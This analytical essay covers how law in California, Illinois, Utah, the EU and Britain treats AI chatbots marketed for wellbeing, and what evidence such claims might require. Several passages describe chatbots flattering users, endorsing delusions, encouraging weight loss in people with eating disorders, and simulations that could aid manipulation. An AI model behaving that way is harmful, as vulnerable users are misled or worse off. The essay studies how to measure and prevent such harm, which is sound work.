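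### State laws that apply whatever the company claims

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". The law defines them by their capabilities, which include meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A company therefore can't avoid the law by leaving out the word "wellbeing", and a general assistant may be covered if it has these capabilities. An operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service, and must publish the details on its website. People injured by a violation can sue.

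From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. The PHQ-9 questionnaire is well supported by evidence, but it asks people directly, while a chatbot company usually has to infer suicidal thoughts from what users write. A company could argue that clinicians' agreement with its detection system is enough evidence. A stricter reading would require it to compare the system's results with clinical interviews of the same users.

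The number of referrals will be hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each product. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals, one from a million users and the other from 100 million. The first may have a higher share of troubled users, a more sensitive detection system or more false alarms. Even with user counts, the reports would not show how many people contacted a crisis service or came to harm.

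A 2025 Illinois law bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy in the state, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Even excellent trial results would not allow a company to offer an AI therapist in Illinois, because the law requires a licensed person rather than proof that the product works.

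Since 2025, Utah has let makers of mental health chatbots defend themselves against a charge of practising without a licence if they meet certain conditions. One is to test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. The comparison is sensible but hard to apply, because so few trials of therapy have monitored harm that researchers know little about the risk of ordinary therapy.

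### Britain and the European Union

The EU also defines medical devices by their intended purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing, as well as general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment must produce a clinical evaluation, and an independent body must assess that evaluation for most therapeutic software. Britain considers what a mental health product does as well as its stated purpose. Its advertising code requires evidence for objective health claims, including trials on people where relevant. So in Britain and the EU, as in the United States, a company can avoid most of the evidence required of a medical device by describing its chatbot as a wellbeing product.

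### The same chatbot under three descriptions

Suppose an American company has a chatbot that talks warmly with people about their problems and remembers earlier conversations. The table shows what the company would have to prove under each of three descriptions of the product.

| Description | Proof before sale | Proof for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| "Treats depression" | Enough evidence for FDA authorisation, probably including a controlled trial | A randomised trial showing a meaningful fall in depression |
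| "Supports your wellbeing" | Usually none, if the FDA accepts that the chatbot is low risk | Generally a randomised trial, if customers would reasonably expect better health |
| "An assistant for everyday questions" | None | Support for any objective claim, such as test results for a claim about accuracy |

Suppose the company runs a trial and gets the same results as Kuta's team did for ChatMind. Depression fell more than in people without a chatbot, but wellbeing did not improve significantly. The company would then have some evidence that its product reduces depression, but it couldn't advertise this without the FDA's permission. It could claim to improve wellbeing without that permission, despite having no good evidence for it. Unless the FTC objected, the wellbeing claim would be the easier one to advertise.

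Under the third description, the company would not have to prove any health benefit, but it would still have duties in California. The chatbot could keep up a relationship with its users, so the company would probably need a suicide-prevention procedure and, from 2027, would have to report its referrals.

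## Proposed standards of evidence for wellbeing claims

Under current law, an American company can usually claim that its assistant supports wellbeing without first showing anyone evidence. Many researchers want to change this, but they disagree about what companies should have to show. Some want AI to meet the standard of evidence used for drugs and psychotherapy. Others want better benchmarks, run independently of the company. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce has proposed splitting the question and using each method for the part it suits.

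### Treating AI like other health care

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, Arthur Kleinman argues that "AI must be treated like any health care intervention." He wants the FDA, state agencies and professional associations to check whether a chatbot's users become suicidal or psychotic, or whether their depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress gets worse. Nicholas Jacobson wants randomised trials, outside audits and continued data collection after approval. He also wants separate safety measures for each condition, because a general depression questionnaire would miss a chatbot encouraging people with eating disorders to lose weight.

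Hank Greely, a law professor, argues in the same volume that companies should prove a product is safe and effective before people use it widely. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can easily control a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too many people have an interest in keeping it. This is a good argument for testing a new therapy app before release, but it comes too late for general-purpose assistants, which are already in wide use.

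General-purpose assistants also have no single use to test. A trial needs a defined group of users, a typical amount of use and a primary endpoint, but people ask the same assistant for recipes, code and comfort. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* similarly argues that everyday use of chatbots complicates the legal idea of "intended use". In Stanford HAI (2025), a response to the FDA, researchers at Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon propose requiring companies to designate a separate version of their chatbot for therapy, which regulators could hold to stricter rules. The researchers expect that many people would still confide in the ordinary version, but a company that advertised the therapy version would at least have a definite product to test.

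The cost of clinical evidence is a more serious objection for small companies. Alison Darcy of Woebot warns that when doing the right thing is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow", companies may behave as if no rules applied to them. Woebot shut down its chatbot while seeking FDA approval. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) attributes the shutdown partly to the agency not having worked out how to regulate such a product, and partly to competition from language-model tools that didn't seek approval. That competition is a reason to apply the rules to those tools too. The largest AI companies could easily afford a trial with a few thousand participants.

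Without a chatbot, some people may get no help at all. AGG's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm's review of the 116 public comments on the FDA's November 2025 meeting, notes that several commenters expected AI to improve access in underserved areas if it had adequate safeguards. If they are right, the fair comparison is with people who get no help and aren't expecting any, and a trial can make that comparison. But most people with a phone can also use a free general-purpose assistant, so the maker of a paid wellbeing app should have to show that its app works better. A chatbot could also make access worse by keeping people away from available care. A health policy professor told Cooper and colleagues that she worries less about an ineffective chatbot than about one that someone uses when they should be seeing a psychiatrist. Trials could check for this by recording whether participants seek treatment.

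### Independent and more realistic benchmarks

The Stanford HAI response emphasizes testing models more than trials. It proposes benchmarks built with clinicians and patients from real multi-turn conversations, covering a range of mental illnesses and kinds of people. It also proposes that companies let researchers run automated tests on the public version of the model. This seems well founded, since Kirgis and colleagues later found large differences between ChatGPT's behaviour in the app and through the API.

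The Stanford group wants the tests run by a trusted outside body, modelled on the US standards institute's face recognition programme. Companies submit their software to the institute, which measures its accuracy and whether it works equally well for different groups. A similar body for chatbots would be much better than having companies test their own models. But the comparison is limited because face recognition software only has to match photographs correctly, whereas a chatbot can write a good reply without helping anyone.

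The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, wants a field of independent "psychosocial" evaluations. It expects public scores to make companies compete on how they treat users, as they already compete on coding. The group acknowledges that flattery and similar behaviour are only proxies for harm, and compares evaluators to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. It wants to measure them anyway because good evidence about social media arrived only after a generation of teenagers had grown up with it.

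ImpactBench is probably closest to what the group has in mind. Outsiders can propose measures for it, and its website gives each model an easy-to-read "nutrition label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall for a score of 0.71, while Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. That gap of 0.02 may depend on which measures the benchmark happens to include, but a parent could take it for a real difference in safety. Outside experts made 33 assessments of whether example conversations properly tested a measure. They answered yes in 20, were unsure in ten and said no in three.

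Even a better benchmark doesn't measure how users are doing afterwards, and supporters of benchmarks mostly accept this. The Stanford group writes that benchmarks can't support claims about clinical outcomes, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say much the same of ImpactBench. They also warn against using its failure rates to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the conversations are deliberate stress tests. So the two camps disagree less about what a score can show than about what to do first. Benchmarks are available now, and a company can use them to fix obvious faults while researchers run the slower studies.

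Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further by making wellbeing itself the target. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. Companies would ask consenting users about regret or progress towards their goals days or weeks later, use scales such as the PERMA-Profiler in studies, and repeat the tests after major updates. The team responds to the objection that such follow-up is intrusive by saying that companies should collect as little as possible and only with permission. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users should choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and should always be able to overrule it.

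Follow-up would fill the main gap in benchmarks, but would not by itself show what the new mode had caused, because people who choose a wellbeing mode and answer questions a month later are likely to differ from other users. A company could solve this by offering the mode to a random half of the users who volunteer for it. If the company also used the answers to train the model, rewarding low regret might teach it to talk people into defending bad decisions. The company would therefore need another measure of wellbeing that it never used in training.

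### Steinhardt's division of labour

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Steinhardt argues that AI increasingly threatens people's control over their own beliefs and actions. In a reply to readers, under the name jsteinhardt, he proposed separating two questions: how a certain behaviour affects people, and how often a given model behaves that way. Researchers would answer the first using existing psychology, long-term studies of people and expert judgement, and the second using simulated conversations. They would then use long-term studies to check that the two answers together predict what happens to users.

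In its simplest form, the prediction for a new version of a model is

predicted change in wellbeing = sum over all behaviours of (effect of the behaviour × change in how often the model shows it)

Suppose a trial finds that people whose assistant flatters them in every conversation end up 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their social lives, about what Ibrahim's trial of sycophancy found. Simulations then show that a company's new model flatters users in 30% of conversations, up from 10%. The predicted loss is the 20-percentage-point increase times 0.20, or 0.04 standard deviations. A trial would need about 10,000 people per group to detect a loss that small directly, while the simulations might take a day. The flattery trial would also remain useful for the company's next model and for other companies' models.

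Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts on health, technology and ethics, and similarly suggest that a wellbeing tool should at least contain an "active ingredient", a method such as cognitive behavioural therapy that earlier research has shown to work. A small company could achieve this as a first step. But a chatbot may deliver a good method badly, as a poor therapist can, and some of the interviewees therefore thought the requirement too lenient.

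The calculation above also assumes that effects grow in proportion to the behaviour. This may not hold, because users' attachment in Kirk's trial was strongest at a moderate level of warmth.

A larger problem is that the same behaviour can help one person and harm another. A psychiatric nurse told Cooper's team that therapy chatbots might worsen obsessive thinking in users with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder. Suppose that encouraging users to talk through their worries raises wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations in most people but lowers it by 1.0 in people with this disorder. The average effect depends on how many of them use the product:

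2% of users have the disorder: 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 1.0 = +0.08

20% of users have the disorder: 0.80 × 0.1 − 0.20 × 1.0 = −0.12

A trial in the general population would find a benefit, but a company that applied the result to an app for anxious people would harm its users. Researchers could estimate the effect separately for each group, although a general-population trial of 2,000 people would include only about 40 with the disorder.

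Behaviours may also have effects in combination that they don't have alone. Anderson's team gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is interested in them. Replying once that the other person is probably just busy does no harm, but when an assistant that is always available repeats this for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth. Researchers can test the combinations they find suspicious, but they can't test every combination. The 14 behaviours that Transluce looked for form 91 pairs, and ImpactBench's 809 measures form more than 326,000.

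Steinhardt's final check on real users is meant to catch such failures. To do so reliably, it would have to compare people randomly assigned to different models, which makes it a trial. His proposal therefore reduces the number of trials companies need, but they still have to run some.

One reader objected that few people would agree to join a study that exposed them to delusion-inducing conversations. Steinhardt pointed to a social media study that avoided this problem by paying a random group of people to stop using Facebook. Another reader warned that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be a good tool for manipulating them. Steinhardt answered that a company could already learn short-term manipulation from its own users, so simulations mainly help outsiders, who have no users to learn from. This answer is persuasive for large companies, but less so for a small group that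 wants to manipulate people and has no users to practise on.

### Testing one assumption at a time

Raman and colleagues start from a particular benchmark and ask what would have to be true for its score to predict how people fare with the product. Having traced about half of the gap in the Oxford-led trial to users' decisions and other things that no benchmark can observe, they propose a procedure in five steps:

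1. Compare the conditions of the benchmark with those in which people will use the product.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations.
3. Measure how much the model's performance drops on them, and improve the model until the drop is small.
4. Rank the remaining assumptions about what users will do, and look for existing evidence on each.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

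The first step relies on a BenchmarkCard, a short form that the benchmark's makers fill in once. It records who wrote the test cases, whether those cases contain all the necessary information, whether the conversation has more than one turn, who makes the final decision and what the score measures. Anyone considering the model then notes which answers hold for their own product. The table applies most of these questions to MindEval, Sword Health's benchmark with simulated patients, using the example of a company that wants to cite it in support of a companion app.

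| Question on the card | MindEval | Does this hold for a companion app? |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays the user? | A language model following a written profile | No, real users may write differently |
| Does the model have the information it needs? | Yes, it gets a summary of the patient's condition | No, it must work out that someone is unwell |
| Does the conversation have several turns? | Yes | Partly, because users come back for months |
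| What does the score measure? | An automated judge's view of the conversation | No, the company's claim is about how users feel |

A sample of the app's conversations would be enough to check the first three rows, but the last needs a study of users.

Raman's team answers the objection that the procedure costs too much by noting that its early steps need only a few samples and show which expensive studies a company can skip. The argument is reasonable, but the procedure has two weaknesses. The people running the evaluation decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable, so a company testing its own product could set a lenient limit. It could guard against this by publishing the limit in advance. The procedure also focuses on typical performance, so a chatbot could pass all five steps and still endanger one user in 100,000. The team acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards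 lead to better decisions. It also wants a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that companies needn't repeat each other's work.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, already includes both clinical and benchmark measures in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for wellness apps, such as symptom reduction compared with a control group and the suicide-risk benchmark VERA-MH. The framework tells developers to revalidate a measure before using it in a new setting. It also cites a meta-analysis of AI chatbots that found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations on depression but no significant effect on overall wellbeing, much as Kuta's trial of ChatMind did. For several measures, however, the framework gives no universal pass mark, which again leaves companies to set their own.

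### Whether benefit to many can justify grave harm to a few

Better evidence would not settle every dispute. Cooper's team found that experts disagreed, largely along professional lines, about whether a chatbot would be acceptable if it slightly improved the lives of millions of people but contributed to a few deaths.

Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology accepted the trade-off in principle. The psychiatric nurse compared it with taking lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that she said causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. She explains the risk to patients, who may reasonably decide to take it. Others, mainly from ethics and design, strongly doubted that population averages were the right basis for the decision. One of them, thinking of a boy who died after using Character.AI, asked whether "for most people, it's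 fine" was the best that designers could do.

The comparison with lamotrigine is useful but limited, because a patient with bipolar disorder who accepts the drug's small risk may also get relief from a serious illness. With a chatbot, the benefits may go mostly to healthy people and the risks to a vulnerable minority. Suppose a chatbot with a million users causes five extra deaths, all among 10,000 users prone to psychosis. The average risk of death is one in 200,000, but the risk for the vulnerable group is one in 2,000, and its members may get no benefit in return. A regulator should therefore compare benefits and risks within each group before combining the results.

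The nurse's patients also know the risk and have someone to call if a rash appears. Most chatbot users have no warning and no one to call, and nobody could warn them accurately because nobody knows how often the harm occurs. Chemists can't easily remove the skin reaction from lamotrigine and keep the benefit, but a company may be able to stop its chatbot from endorsing delusions without making it less helpful to anyone else. If it can, the chatbot's average benefit doesn't justify leaving the fault in place.

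Cooper's team suggests other ways to judge such products. One approach would protect some rights regardless of a product's benefits, which might mean that a chatbot must never encourage suicide. Behaviour tests would matter more under such a rule, since a company could break it even if nobody died. Another approach would weigh adults' freedom to choose risky products against society's interest in health.

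The experts also disagreed about products that do very little. One saw nothing wrong with an ineffective chatbot unless someone could show it had harmed a person. Others thought limited usefulness was enough to make it irresponsible, particularly when the main evidence for it is that users say they like it. Proving that a product is safe doesn't answer this second criticism.

### An illustration with an invented assistant

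Suppose a company wants to advertise that Harbour, its general-purpose assistant with 20 million adult users, supports wellbeing. Harbour is invented, and the times in the table are rough guesses. The company first has to replace "supports wellbeing" with testable claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who would produce it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour asks about immediate danger and offers a route to human help in at least 98% of conversations where a user may be suicidal | 2,000 test conversations in the public app | An independent testing body with clinicians | 3 months, then repeated after every update |
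| People who use Harbour for 12 weeks have better wellbeing than they would without it | A randomised trial with 2,400 people | A university team with full control of the results | 15 months |
| Harbour causes no more than 5 extra psychiatric emergency visits per 10,000 users a year | A randomised study linked to health records | Health systems and independent epidemiologists | About 3 years |

For the behaviour claim, the testers would base the conversations on messages that real users had agreed to share, and would include people who never use the word "suicide". If Harbour failed in 20 of the 2,000 conversations, its failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%, so the claim would hold for conversations like these. Clinicians should mark every conversation in the first test, because an automated judge could miss some of the dangerous replies, as the judges tried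 for VERA-MH did. This would take about 670 hours, or three weeks for a team of six, if two clinicians read each conversation and spent ten minutes each on it. An automated judge could then repeat the test after each update, with clinicians checking its failures and a sample of its passes.

Testing the effect claim requires human participants. One group of 800 would use Harbour, another would spend the same time writing a diary, and a third would receive no intervention and not expect one. The diary group would be an active control. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which appears to report the Flourish trial, had none. The primary endpoint would be the score on a validated wellbeing scale at 12 weeks, with another measurement at six months. The team would also record loneliness, time spent with other people, and visits to a doctor or therapist.

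The group sizes depend on the benefit the company expects. Suppose Harbour's true benefit over no product is 0.20 standard deviations. If 90% of the Harbour group use it and 10% of the control group use something similar, the expected difference between the groups is about 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting that takes 625 people per group, or about 800 if a fifth drop out. A trial of this size could easily miss a smaller advantage over the diary. If Harbour were better than nothing but no better than the diary, the company could truthfully claim a benefit but could not attribute it to anything special about its assistant. The company would also have to keep the participants on one version of Harbour, and its claim would weaken as the public version changed.

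If 50 in 10,000 adults normally visit an emergency department in a psychiatric crisis each year, researchers testing the rare-harm claim would need to follow about 310,000 people per group for a year to rule out five more per 10,000. That assumes everyone offered Harbour uses it and nobody in the control group does. If only half of those offered it used it, the study would need four times as many people. The company could recruit so many people only with the help of large health systems, by giving free access to a random half of the patients who agreed to share their records. A study of 310,000 people per group would still be too small to settle whether Harbour raised the suicide rate by half.

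While that study ran, the company could collect reports of suspected harm from users, families and doctors, and have outside clinicians review them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) did something similar with 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed someone's mental health. It described what the chatbots had done in these cases, but it was not designed to estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it. Harbour's testers could add the patterns it described to their conversations within weeks. Until the large study had results, the company would have no basis for advertising a rate of serious harm, however few reports it had received.
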